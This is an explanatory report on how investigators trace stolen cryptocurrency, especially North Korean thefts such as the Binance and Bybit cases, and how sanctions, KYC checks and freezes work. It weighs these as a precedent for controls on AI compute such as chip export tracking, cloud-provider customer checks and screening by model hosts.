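# Blockchain tracing and sanctions as a precedent for tracking misused AI compute

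## What is being compared, and why?

Blockchain tracing means following cryptocurrency from holder to holder through public transaction records. Investigators combine it with sanctions, customer checks at crypto companies and blocks on stolen tokens. Their most important target is North Korea, whose hackers steal cryptocurrency to help pay for its weapons programmes. In the largest theft so far, at the end of October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

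Several researchers and at least one large technology company have proposed similar controls for AI compute, meaning the specialised chips, and time on them, used to train and run AI models. Companies that sell chips, rent them out or host models would each do some of what a crypto exchange does now, such as identifying customers, looking for signs of misuse and refusing service to the wrong people. Whether that would work is partly a question about AI, but governments also have several years of results from cryptocurrency to help them judge.

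### Cryptocurrency in brief

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, with identical copies kept on many computers belonging to different people. New transactions go at the end in batches called blocks, and the older ones are hard to alter. On most blockchains, including those of Bitcoin and Ethereum, anyone with an internet connection can see the amount, time, sender and recipient of every transfer ever made.

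A blockchain transaction identifies its sender and recipient only by address. An address is a string of characters that works like an account number with no name attached, and anyone can create thousands of them for free. Chain analytics is the work of inferring who controls which addresses and following the funds between them. A wallet is the software or device that keeps the secret keys to one or more addresses. Anyone who has an address's key can move its coins, so a thief who gets the key needs no one's permission, and no bank can reverse the payment.

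Most people buy and sell cryptocurrency through an exchange, a company that swaps it for ordinary money or other cryptocurrencies and usually holds its customers' coins in its own wallets. In many countries, know-your-customer (KYC) rules require exchanges to establish who their customers are before and while serving them. Exchanges are a chokepoint because most users must go through one and the few companies that run them have to answer to governments. Stablecoins provide another chokepoint. A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar, and the company that issues it can often freeze the tokens at specific addresses so that they can no longer be moved. Exchanges and courts can also impose freezes.

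Other services have no such gatekeeper, or have one that is reluctant to act. A mixer pools many users' coins so that deposits are hard to match to withdrawals. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, typically by locking coins on the first and issuing equivalents on the second. Decentralised finance (DeFi) programs let people trade and lend on a blockchain without handing their money to a company. After the Binance theft, the FBI asked the whole industry to block the thieves' addresses. Several platforms answered that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone from making transactions (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

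### The North Korean groups, and why they need cash-out

The press tends to call all of North Korea's hackers Lazarus Group. The fullest public account of who they are is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, run the team, which continues the work of a disbanded United Nations panel. The report places most of the country's hacking expertise in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, and uses the name Lazarus only for four groups under one of the bureau's units, the 110 Research Institute.

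Of the four, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore matter most for cryptocurrency. Both grew out of a team that the bureau set up in 2016 or 2017 specifically to steal it. CryptoCore approaches large numbers of people with fake job offers and meeting invitations. According to *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, by the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun, TraderTraitor almost exclusively targets exchanges and other companies with large reserves. US agencies blame it for the Binance theft and for the $1.4 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. The other two are Citrine Sleet, known for spreading fake trading software, and Temp.Hermit, which the monitoring team links to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017.

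The names for the hackers behind these thefts overlap heavily. CISA's *TraderTraitor*, an advisory from three US agencies, equates this group with Lazarus Group, APT38, BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima. The overlap causes fewer legal problems than one might expect. A sanctions listing names a person, entity or wallet address that people under a country's jurisdiction may not deal with. The United Nations listed the bureau itself in 2016, and member states must freeze the assets of anyone acting on its behalf, whatever security companies call them.

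North Korea also sends IT workers abroad, or has them work remotely, under false identities. Most only earn wages for the state, but some also steal from their employers.

Hackers targeted banks before they targeted crypto companies. In 2016, hackers who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent 36 transfer requests to the New York Federal Reserve, trying to steal almost $1 billion, samczsun recounts. They got $81 million. Stealing from a bank this way means moving the money through other banks, any of which can delay or question a payment, whereas stealing cryptocurrency involves no other institution, at least at first.

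Institutions become involved again at the end, during cash-out, when somebody turns stolen coins into ordinary money or goods. Until then, the coins do little for a missile programme. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that North Koreans abroad and foreign helpers do the converting, relying heavily on private currency traders in China. The team also found North Korean officials using stablecoins instead of ordinary money in deals for military equipment and for copper, a raw material for munitions.

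In one unusual case, thieves stole far more than they could cash out. In March 2024, someone who was probably a North Korean IT worker used inside access at Munchables, a game that runs on a blockchain called Blast, to take about $62.5 million. The thieves cashed out only $6,220. The fast bridges from Blast to other blockchains capped each transfer at a tiny amount, and the one bridge without a cap had a 14-day wait. The next day, after talking to Blast's creator, they returned the money. The monitoring team attributes much of this to inexperience, since the thieves knew more about writing software than about laundering. Its account describes slow transfers as the obstacle and doesn't mention sanctions or KYC checks.

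TraderTraitor does not have this problem. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that the group quickly passes its stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If Barnhart is right, a freeze can cost North Korea nothing, though launderers who keep losing money would presumably pay less for the next batch of stolen funds. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, said in an editorial that North Korea had converted all of the Bybit money into ordinary currency.

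### Chips, rented chips and hosted models

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. The compute comes mostly from graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips first designed to draw images on screens. The most advanced versions now fill data centres. Training, when a model learns from data, uses the most compute. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a machine in Iowa that had more than 10,000 top-end GPUs when it opened in 2020, according to *Governing AI*, a Microsoft policy paper from May 2023. Running a finished model for many users also takes large data centres, though less specialised ones.

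Policymakers like compute as a point of intervention because chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to intervene there. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models have these properties to a lesser degree because people can copy them.

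A developer that wants compute can buy chips and build a data centre, but many rent from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that hires out computing power over the internet by the hour. Most people who use AI instead use a model that its developer hosts, either in a chat window or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers. These customers have no direct access to the chips or the model itself.

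A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Some developers give this file away as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In 2023 Microsoft called it "currently trivial" to move weights from country to country.

### Where the comparison came from

The same Microsoft paper proposed that governments license the data centres behind the most capable models and that the operators check who is using them. It described this as applying to AI "a principle developed for banking". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) credited Microsoft with the suggestion and set out a detailed scheme modelled on banks' KYC rules.

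The explicit borrowing was from banks, which are an easy model because large sums of ordinary money rarely move without a licensed institution in the middle. Cryptocurrency can move without one, as can chips once somebody has bought them and model weights once somebody has published them. Crypto is therefore a harder test of the same tools, and it includes a hostile state as an adversary. It also leaves a public record, which makes failures easier to count.

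### Three problems under one word

"Compute" covers at least three kinds of misuse, and they have little in common beyond the hardware.

Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which its sale was not authorised. Egan and Heim note that nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it. In their view, a few smuggled chips hardly matter, but a buyer can pool enough of them to matter. Of the three, diversion is closest to the movement of stolen cryptocurrency, because in both cases an asset passes from hand to hand while investigators try to locate it.

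Rented chips raise a different problem, because no hardware crosses a border. The customer may be a company that export rules bar from buying the chips, or one planning a malicious project. When Egan and Heim wrote, US rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but left Chinese firms free to use the same chips through the cloud. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off, which puts it in much the same position as an exchange with a suspicious account.

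Harm through a hosted model need not involve much compute. The course provider BlueDot, which separates checks by cloud providers on developers from checks by AI companies on their users, gives the example of a request to find security holes at a bank. An AI company might reasonably help a genuine security firm with that and refuse an unknown entity in North Korea. In a milder case that has already happened, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a North Korean campaign that used ChatGPT and similar tools to invent identities for remote job applications. Writing a fake CV takes very little compute, so a rule that applies only above a large compute threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed, would not cover it. They meant their scheme for the training of very powerful models and said it would not catch everything.

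Tracking diverted chips, rented compute and requests to AI companies would miss someone who downloads an open-weight model and misuses it on lawfully bought hardware.

### Three tests

For stolen coins and each kind of compute misuse, the tests are whether someone can see the activity, identify who is behind it, and stop it in time.

Stolen cryptocurrency is relatively easy to trace because transactions are recorded on a public ledger. Greig reported that within days of the Binance theft, the analytics firm Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets across 11 blockchains through which the money had moved. AI has no public ledger, and the information is split among private companies. The chip maker knows its first buyer, the cloud provider knows the hours it has billed, and the model's developer can read the requests. Whether computing is suspect also depends on its purpose, whereas a coin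 is suspect because of its origin. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what compute providers could do for regulators, therefore treats identifying the kind of job a customer is running as a separate technical task from adding up the compute. Egan and Heim concede that a provider will often struggle to verify what a customer says about its purpose, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data.

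Identifying who stole coins and identifying who holds them now are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. The FBI named TraderTraitor as the Binance thief within about three days, but Barnhart thinks that people who believe they are watching North Korea move the money are really watching Chinese launderers. Rented compute could pose the same problem, because the firm on the contract may be a front for somebody else.

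The Binance case also shows why the third test includes a time limit. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that crypto platforms froze about $2.7 billion, and that the US Justice Department has since obtained court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it. More than half of the stolen funds were not stopped in time, even though they were visible on public ledgers.

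Sastry and colleagues use a similar scheme for AI, in which control over compute lets governments see what is happening, influence who can build what, and enforce rules. They treat seeing activity and identifying who is behind it as one category, but the crypto cases give good reason to separate them. Speed should also be its own category, because the time available to act varies so much. Stolen coins can change wallets in seconds. Training a leading model ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a cloud provider that takes several days to investigate a customer may still be able to act in time. A hosted model delivers a harmful answer almost at once, and closing the account afterwards does not undo that.

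## How is stolen cryptocurrency traced, and how reliable is the tracing?

A public ledger shows addresses but not names, so investigators have to infer who is moving stolen coins. Some of their methods come close to deduction, others are educated guesses, and a long trace usually depends on both.

### Addresses that sign together

Chain analytics started with Bitcoin, and its oldest method relies on how Bitcoin payments work. A Bitcoin wallet holds separate lumps of bitcoin, each received in an earlier payment and held at an address with its own secret key. The owner has to spend a lump whole, and when no lump is large enough, the wallet combines several in one transaction. *Heuristic*, a page by a Florida criminal defence firm, quotes a federal court's example of a wallet with 1.5, 2 and 3 bitcoin at three addresses. To pay 4.5 bitcoin, the owner has to spend from two of the addresses and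 sign with both keys.

Analysts assume that one person or organisation controls every address that signs a given transaction. They call this rule of thumb the co-spend heuristic and the resulting group of addresses a cluster. They merge clusters that share an address. If addresses A and B sign one payment, and B and C sign another, all three go into the same cluster even though A and C never appeared together. The cluster of a big service can contain millions of transactions.

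Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, pointed out in the paper introducing the currency that a payment combining bitcoin from several addresses reveals that the addresses have the same owner. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) used this rule to chart who was paying whom in Bitcoin's early economy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) found that this simple rule worked so well largely because people reuse addresses and combine bitcoin from different addresses when they don't need to.

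The ledger shows which keys signed a transaction, and analysts assume that one person held them all. This is usually a good assumption, since anyone with your key can take your coins. It fails for Coinjoins, transactions in which several people deliberately combine their payments and each signs only for their own coins. An analyst who mistakes a Coinjoin for an ordinary payment will merge strangers into one cluster. Commercial tracing companies say they can detect most Coinjoins and skip them.

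### Finding the change

Co-spending misses any address that never signs alongside another, so analysts also look for change. Somebody who pays 4.5 bitcoin out of lumps worth 5 gets about 0.5 back, usually at a new address that their wallet creates automatically. The ledger lists both amounts as outputs of the transaction but doesn't label which is the change. An analyst who identifies it correctly gains another of the sender's addresses and can follow the next payment too. A wrong guess adds the recipient, possibly a shop or an exchange, to the sender's cluster.

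Identifying the change is a guess, though often a well-founded one. People tend to pay round amounts, so an untidy number is more likely to be change. Wallet programs also tend to use the same settings from one transaction to the next, so if only one of the two outputs is later spent with the sender's usual settings, that output is probably the change. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, compiled 26 such rules and found that their usefulness changed over the years. Clues from round amounts weakened, while clues from wallet settings improved as Bitcoin added more features.

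Guesses about change matter most in a peel chain, where a wallet starts with a large sum, pays out a little, sends the change to a new address, and repeats the process from there. To follow the chain, an investigator must identify the change correctly at every hop. If each choice were right 99% of the time and the mistakes were independent, a 50-hop trace would be entirely correct only about 60% of the time.

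Sometimes a later transaction confirms the guesses made along a peel chain. Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, a company that sells tracing software to governments and banks, described one such case in evidence quoted on the Florida firm's page. If coins at the end of the chain are spent in the same transaction as coins from an address at its beginning, the same wallet must have controlled the whole chain. The guesses in between are then about as reliable as the co-spend rule.

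### Putting names to clusters

The owner of a cluster stays unknown until somebody links one of its addresses to a real-world identity. Meiklejohn's team did this by buying goods and services with bitcoin and noting which addresses received the money. Undercover agents do the same with criminal services. Investigators also identify addresses from leaked data, court documents, keys found on computers that police have seized, and exchanges that share their own addresses with tracing companies.

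Exchange records are usually the most useful evidence for identifying a person. When coins from a suspect cluster arrive at an exchange, investigators can see on the ledger which exchange received them and subpoena its know-your-customer (KYC) files for the account holder's name. Many traces therefore end in an ordinary request for business records, and the identification is only as reliable as the exchange's identity checks.

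A label applies to every address in its cluster, so a single test purchase can identify thousands of addresses, but a mistake in the label can also spread to all of them. According to *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023), a wrongly labelled starting address inflates the estimated income of the criminal group it is assigned to. Researchers who scan web pages for strings that look like addresses can also collect strings that aren't addresses, unless they verify the checksum built into every real one.

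### Ethereum, bridges and mixers

The methods described so far for grouping addresses apply to Bitcoin and currencies built like it. An Ethereum account has one running balance, like a bank account, and an ordinary transfer has one sender and no change, so analysts can't use co-spending or change to group addresses. *Extending Blockchain Untraceability with Plausible Deniability* (2026) describes Ethereum tracing as having no standard heuristic. Analysts follow the visible transfers and use narrower rules to group addresses. When coins move to a fresh address, the transfer alone doesn't show whether the thief still controls them or has paid somebody else.

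To trace coins across a bridge, analysts match the deposit on one blockchain to the payout on another. If the bridge publishes a reference that appears on both blockchains, the match is close to certain. Otherwise, analysts look for a payout of about the right size at about the right time. *LOCARD* (2026), a paper on automating this work with AI agents, scores software by how often the true match is its top candidate, in its top three, and so on up to its top 50. This scoring implies that the software produces a ranked shortlist, and that some entries belong to people with no connection to the theft.

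The same paper includes labelled examples from the laundering of the Bybit money. Its data include a surge of swaps from ether, Ethereum's currency, into bitcoin between 1 and 3 March 2025, about a week after the theft. Starting from one of the thieves' addresses, the researchers found groups of satellite addresses with common ancestors up to three steps back. They think this is only part of the network. That is a modest result for such a closely watched theft, although exchanges and police have private records that academics don't.

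Mixers leave investigators the least evidence. Investigators can follow coins into a mixer with ordinary tracing, but matching a particular deposit to a particular withdrawal is a statistical inference from amounts and times, and it weakens as the number of customers grows. If only three customers used the mixer that day, and one deposited ten coins shortly before somebody withdrew slightly less than ten, the match is plausible. If 3,000 customers moved similar amounts, it is close to worthless. A large theft can help investigators because the stolen coins may make up most of the pool. If thieves put in 900 of the 1,000 coins, most of the coins that come out are theirs, even if nobody can match individual withdrawals to deposits.

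### Counting stolen coins after they mix

Even if investigators know who controls every address, they may be unable to determine how much stolen money went where.

If an Ethereum wallet receives 30 stolen coins and then 70 clean ones, the ledger records only a balance of 100. If the wallet then makes two payments of 50, there is no fact about which payment contained the stolen coins, so analysts have to pick a rule for assigning them.

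| Rule | Marked in first payment of 50 | Marked in second payment of 50 | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Haircut | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First in, first out | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose a wallet receives 30 stolen coins, then 70 clean ones, and then makes a payment of 50. Under the poison rule, any contact with stolen coins makes everything suspect, so all 50 coins are treated as tainted. Under the haircut rule, each payment carries the same proportion of stolen coins as the wallet, here 30%, so 15 of the 50 count as stolen. Under first in, first out, coins leave in the order they arrived, so the payment contains all 30 stolen coins and 20 clean ones.

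An exchange that rejects any deposit more than 40% stolen would reject both payments under the poison rule, only the first under first in, first out, and neither under the haircut rule. If the recipient of the first payment then adds it to a wallet that already holds 950 clean coins, the poison rule makes all 1,000 suspect because of a theft of 30. The haircut rule counts 15 of the 1,000 as stolen, a share so small that most businesses would ignore it. First in, first out still counts 30 as stolen, but treats them as spent only after the 950 clean coins.

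None of the rules is satisfactory. The poison rule overcounts, and after enough transfers it would implicate a large part of the economy. The haircut rule preserves the total but spreads it thinly across people who did nothing wrong. First in, first out also preserves the total, but its result depends on the order in which the coins arrived. Had the clean coins arrived before the stolen ones, the first payment would have been entirely clean and the second would have contained all 30 stolen coins. *ABF-Bench* (2026), another paper on AI tracing agents, describes this kind of analysis as allocating mixed value "under explicit assumptions". Published totals of laundered money are estimates for the same reason, and analysts who agree on every transaction can still reach different totals.

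In Bitcoin, lumps of money stay separate until a transaction combines them. A wallet with a stolen lump of 30 and a clean lump of 70 could pay 50 out of the clean lump, and the ledger would show that it had. The counting rules become necessary once both lumps go into the same transaction.

### Tests against known ownership

To measure how often clustering is wrong, researchers need addresses whose owners they already know, and these are hard to get. According to *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019), wrong clusters can lead to missed or false convictions.

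The best early test was in 2015, when Jonas Nick, a student at ETH Zürich, used a weakness in a Bitcoin wallet program to obtain the addresses of 37,585 real wallets. The co-spending rule alone linked on average more than 69% of a wallet's addresses. This figure does not measure how often the rule wrongly linked addresses belonging to different people.

*How to Peel a Million* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2022) tested a way to detect false clusters. Chainalysis supplied addresses of services whose clusters it had verified, typically by asking the service, and about 20,000 Coinjoin transactions, which produce false clusters by construction. The researchers selected 60 genuine and 60 false clusters of comparable size and date, then trained a program to distinguish them by patterns in their transactions. It classified 89% correctly, compared with 87.5% for an existing open-source Coinjoin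 detector. The new program accepted 6 of the false clusters as genuine and rejected 7 genuine ones, while the older detector accepted 12 and rejected 3.

The same study tested methods for spotting change. The team's own method, which makes no choice when zero or several outputs fit the cluster's habits, got 0.02% of the links wrong, or one in 5,000. The next-best method got 12.7% wrong, about one in eight. That difference is a good reason to ask which method produced a trace before trusting it.

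The 0.02% covers only clusters that belonged to services, which are easier to follow because they generate payments by script and so behave consistently. A thief moving coins between private wallets may be less regular. The researchers also dropped the largest genuine clusters and all the small ones to balance the sample. They couldn't have done the work at this scale without data from Chainalysis, a company with an interest in how well clustering performs, though the researchers, not the company, designed the test.

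Möser and Narayanan tested change identification at a far larger scale. When a wallet later spends its change alongside an address from the original payment, the co-spend rule reveals which output was the change. They collected 35.26 million transactions where this had happened, hid the answer, and trained a program to predict it. With wrong answers limited to 0.06% of cases, the program found the change 82% of the time, compared with about 39% for a vote among the individual rules.

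They then applied the program to about 300 million other transactions, with an even stricter limit of 0.044% false positives. It put 223.9 million addresses into one giant cluster, which absorbed 113 of the 273 clusters with known labels, such as exchanges and gambling sites. Across 300 million transactions, a false-positive rate of 0.044% could produce around 130,000 wrong links, and one wrong link between two busy exchanges is enough to merge them. When the researchers mechanically applied a rule from the 2013 paper, it did even worse, merging 177 of the 273, although Meiklejohn and colleagues had warned that the rule needed human supervision.

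The fix was to use the program's predictions about payments as well as change. If A clearly paid B, the software must never merge A with B. With that constraint, only seven pairs of labelled clusters merged by mistake. The number rose to 12 when the permitted error rate was loosened to 0.1%, and to 60 at 1%. Clustering can therefore work on the whole ledger, provided that somebody checks for collapses and accepts missing many true links. The study's main weakness is that its answer key comes from the co-spend rule, so any mistakes in that rule carry over.

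Better clustering also raised the estimated flow of bitcoin from 15 darknet markets (illegal online shops) to exchanges by 13.8%.

More recent research examines whether AI agents can run an entire investigation. After years of work on separate components, such as classifying a suspicious transaction, *AMLBench* (2026) argues that tests should pose whole cases. In *ABF-Bench*, an agent starts from a few known addresses, has a limited budget for looking up records, and must produce a map of where the money went, backed by transactions on the ledger. This is a sensible test of whether the agent followed the money correctly. But because the agent's answers are checked against the ledger, it can't test whether the agent is right about who owns an address, which is where the older methods go wrong.

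### The Bitcoin Fog case

The most thorough public examination of commercial tracing took place in a criminal court in Washington, D.C. US prosecutors said that Bitcoin Fog, a mixer, handled close to $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million connected to darknet markets. Police arrested Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, in April 2021 and accused him of running it. A jury convicted him in March 2024, and he was sentenced to 12.5 years, according to the journalists L33tz and Baydakova. Some of the blockchain evidence dated from 2011, a decade before the arrest. Kappos and colleagues cite the case as an example of what a permanent ledger makes possible. They used their own peel-chain method to link a withdrawal from an exchange account associated with Sterlingov to a deposit into the mixer.

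The government's experts, Bisbee and the FBI's Luke Scholl, used Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software, to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog. Reactor combines the co-spend rule, behavioural rules that Chainalysis writes for particular services, and information from outside the ledger, such as leaks and exchange records. Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science" and asked the judge to exclude it, arguing that nobody had peer reviewed it and that it had no known error rate.

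Both objections were factually correct. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, however, a judge weighs peer review and error rates along with testing and general acceptance, and failing on one doesn't automatically exclude the evidence. *Blockchain analysis and related expert testimony admissible in criminal trial* (Ballard Spahr, 2024), a law firm's account of the ruling, explains why the judge admitted the evidence. Scholl testified that subpoenas to exchanges routinely confirmed Reactor's attributions. Agents had sent undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog, and Scholl's manual tracing matched the software's result. A competitor's software had produced similar but slightly different clusters. In one check, a cooperating defendant reviewed a set of clustered addresses, and the match was 99.9146%. Sterlingov's pretrial testimony also agreed with Reactor's links between the mixer and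 his accounts.

This is decent evidence, but it isn't a measured error rate. Asking an exchange whether an address is really theirs is a fair test because the answer can be no, but darknet markets and mixers don't answer subpoenas, so they can't be checked this way. Agreement between two companies' programs is weaker evidence than it looks when both start from the co-spend rule. The 99.9146% figure comes from a single review. If the same rate applied to the Bitcoin Fog cluster, about 770 of its 900,000 addresses would be wrong. That would hardly affect the estimate of the mixer's size, but it could matter a great deal to the owner of one of those addresses. Bisbee said that Reactor errs towards leaving addresses out, which protects innocent people but means that investigators lose track of some stolen money.

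The judge also noted that the prosecution had other evidence, including material found in Sterlingov's possession, online forum posts and analysis of internet addresses. The defence could still challenge the software before the jury.

Critics object most to the secrecy. *Problems with Heuristics in Crypto Tracing*, by the same Florida defence firm, calls the settings of such software "closely guarded corporate secrets" and the process a black box. In a 2023 court filing, Chainalysis opposed giving the defence its source code, calling the request a "fishing expedition", but offered more information about its heuristics. The defence received further details under an order restricting who could see them. The government's argument for that order, reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, was that the details included exactly how Chainalysis weighs each behavioural rule and what would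 make it leave an address out of a cluster, and that criminals who knew this could adjust their behaviour.

Anyone can check Chainalysis's co-spending clusters against the public ledger, which is a real advantage over most forensic software. The judge wrote that a sceptic could check Reactor's clusters using the ledger, "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work", but this is much less convincing for the behavioural rules. An outsider can see the transactions but can't check the reason for grouping them without knowing the rule. The argument that disclosure would tip off criminals is reasonable, but it only justifies hiding the rules. Without revealing them, an independent laboratory could create its own wallets, keep the list of owners sealed, run the commercial tools on the wallets and publish how often each tool was wrong.

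On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer sufficiently reliable, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The decision makes it harder for future defendants to keep this kind of evidence out of court. It has less bearing on how well stolen ether can be traced across bridges, because the dispute over Reactor was about clustering Bitcoin addresses. Prosecutors also had years to corroborate the tracing, whereas an exchange may have only minutes to decide whether to hold a suspicious deposit.

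## What must crypto companies check, refuse and freeze?

An exchange that receives a suspicious deposit has to consider two sets of laws. Sanctions law forbids it to deal with certain people, however careful it has been. Anti-money-laundering law requires procedures such as checking who its customers are, and the exchange can be punished for skipping them. Tracing helps with both, but it hinders a thief only if some company handling the coins has the duty and the power to act.

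### Listing an address

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the main US sanctions list. It began including crypto addresses in 2018, according to *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021), a summary by the law firm Cooley.

OFAC lists people and organisations, and includes crypto addresses in their entries as identifying details, much like passport numbers. It warns in *Questions on Virtual Currency* that the addresses it publishes are "not likely to be exhaustive". The duty to block therefore covers all of a listed person's coins, including those at addresses OFAC does not know about. It also covers any company at least half owned by listed people, even if OFAC has not named it.

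The rules bind US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone in the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. The North Korea rules also cover some foreign companies that Americans own or control. Other foreigners can be penalized for causing an American to break sanctions, and OFAC can list people who give a listed person material support.

A US company that finds it holds a listed person's coins must deny everyone access to them and report them to OFAC within 10 business days, then again every year. The owner can apply to have the coins released. The company must refuse some other payments without freezing the money, such as a payment involving a person in Iran who isn't on the list.

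Liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was dealing with a listed person, according to its 2021 guidance for crypto companies. But OFAC treats a good compliance programme as a mitigating factor, and it may halve the base penalty for a company that reports its own violation.

Strict liability gives companies a reason to look beyond the published addresses. OFAC's free search tool returns only exact matches, so it misses any new address that a listed person creates. OFAC has suggested that companies use the listed addresses to find others in the same wallet, which is the clustering described in the previous section. A company that relies on clustering can misidentify who owns an address, and an exchange that fears a fine has more reason to worry about missing a listed person than about freezing the wrong person's funds.

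### The listing of 28 October 2026

On 28 October 2026, OFAC sanctioned ten people and one organisation for their part in North Korea's IT worker scheme. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026) reports that Vitold Obertas, a Russian, had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials since January 2025 and handled at least $1.25 million in other currencies. It also reports that Ilya Boykov, another Russian, had exchanged about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency since 2024 for a North Korean company called Alis. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, instead puts Obertas's cryptocurrency total at $3.5 million or more.

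The organisation is the First Financial and Technical Development Center, a North Korean business in Vladivostok. Six of the ten people are IT workers who had earned the center more than $750,000 since 2025. Two others lead teams of IT workers in Russia.

Only three of the eleven North Korean entries in OFAC's *North Korea Designations; Democratic Republic of the Congo-related Designations* (2026) include crypto addresses. They list eight different addresses on Ethereum and Tron, a blockchain widely used for stablecoins. One Ethereum address is listed for both Russians. For the other seven people, an exchange can check a name, date of birth and passport number against its records, but these are of limited use against people whose job depends on stolen identities. The only passport listed for Boykov expired in 2009, when he was 15.

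A crypto company that did its own tracing might have found Obertas sooner. TRM Labs, a tracing company, saw stablecoin transfers sent directly to his addresses from Amnokgang, a North Korean firm that OFAC had listed in March, according to 品傳媒's *美財政部制裁10人1實體 打擊北韓IT工作者詐騙 俄籍中介涉加密兌換550萬美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Anyone who could identify Amnokgang's addresses could follow that link without waiting for OFAC to name him. When OFAC did name him, he had been converting money for about 21 months.

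Identifying a sanctioned person's crypto address is a fairly ordinary use of sanctions. In 2022 OFAC also listed Tornado Cash, a mixer that ran largely on software nobody could switch off, and that listing was challenged in court.

### Identity checks and suspicious-activity reports

US law puts crypto exchanges in the same category as money-transfer companies such as Western Union. They must have a written anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another part of the Treasury. The tax authority inspects them, but its inspector general has found that the office responsible is struggling with the work.

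A suspicious-activity report gives investigators a lead, which sometimes results in sanctions, but it doesn't stop the payment. Coinbase, a US exchange, says its communications with the government led to sanctions on an address that was linked to Mexico's Sinaloa cartel and had received more than $700,000 from Coinbase accounts.

FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule for stablecoin issuers, gives some idea of how often companies report suspicious activity compared with how often they stop payments. Between January 2015 and November 2025, FinCEN received about 55,000 suspicious-activity reports that mentioned a specific stablecoin. OFAC received about 5,800 reports of blocked property and 3,000 of rejected transactions. FinCEN therefore received roughly six reports for every one OFAC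 received, though many of FinCEN's concerned fraud and other crimes that sanctions don't cover.

KYC checks can also reveal very little even when they work as designed. Police in Minnesota subpoenaed customer files from Binance while investigating an investment scam that cost a man more than $1 million. One file was for a woman with an address in a rural Chinese village, whose account had moved more than $7 million within months. Another was for a 24-year-old in a village in Myanmar, whose account had moved $2 million in nine months. Neither file recorded where the money came from or what business the customer was in. Erin West, a former prosecutor who reviewed the files, thought criminals had opened the accounts in other people's names or used trafficking victims to open them. Binance declined to comment on the case.

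The amounts were the obvious warning sign. An exchange could catch cases like this without tracing, by comparing an account's activity with what it knows about the customer.

### The travel rule

One exchange's identity checks are of little use to another unless the first sends the information along with the money. The "travel rule" requires a company that sends funds to pass details of the sender and recipient to the company that receives them. The rule first applied to bank transfers, and in 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, extended its version to crypto companies.

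In the United States the threshold is $3,000, and FinCEN has held since 2019 that the rule already covers cryptocurrency. In 2020 it proposed a much lower threshold for transfers across US borders and wording that would have explicitly applied the rule to crypto. It dropped the plan in early November 2026, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported.

Under the travel rule, a company can only pass on what it knows. Someone who keeps coins in their own wallet has no company to identify them, and stolen coins usually start in such wallets. An exchange that receives coins from one has to rely on tracing instead.

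### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

An exchange can freeze only the coins it holds for customers, but a stablecoin issuer can also freeze its tokens in a thief's own wallet.

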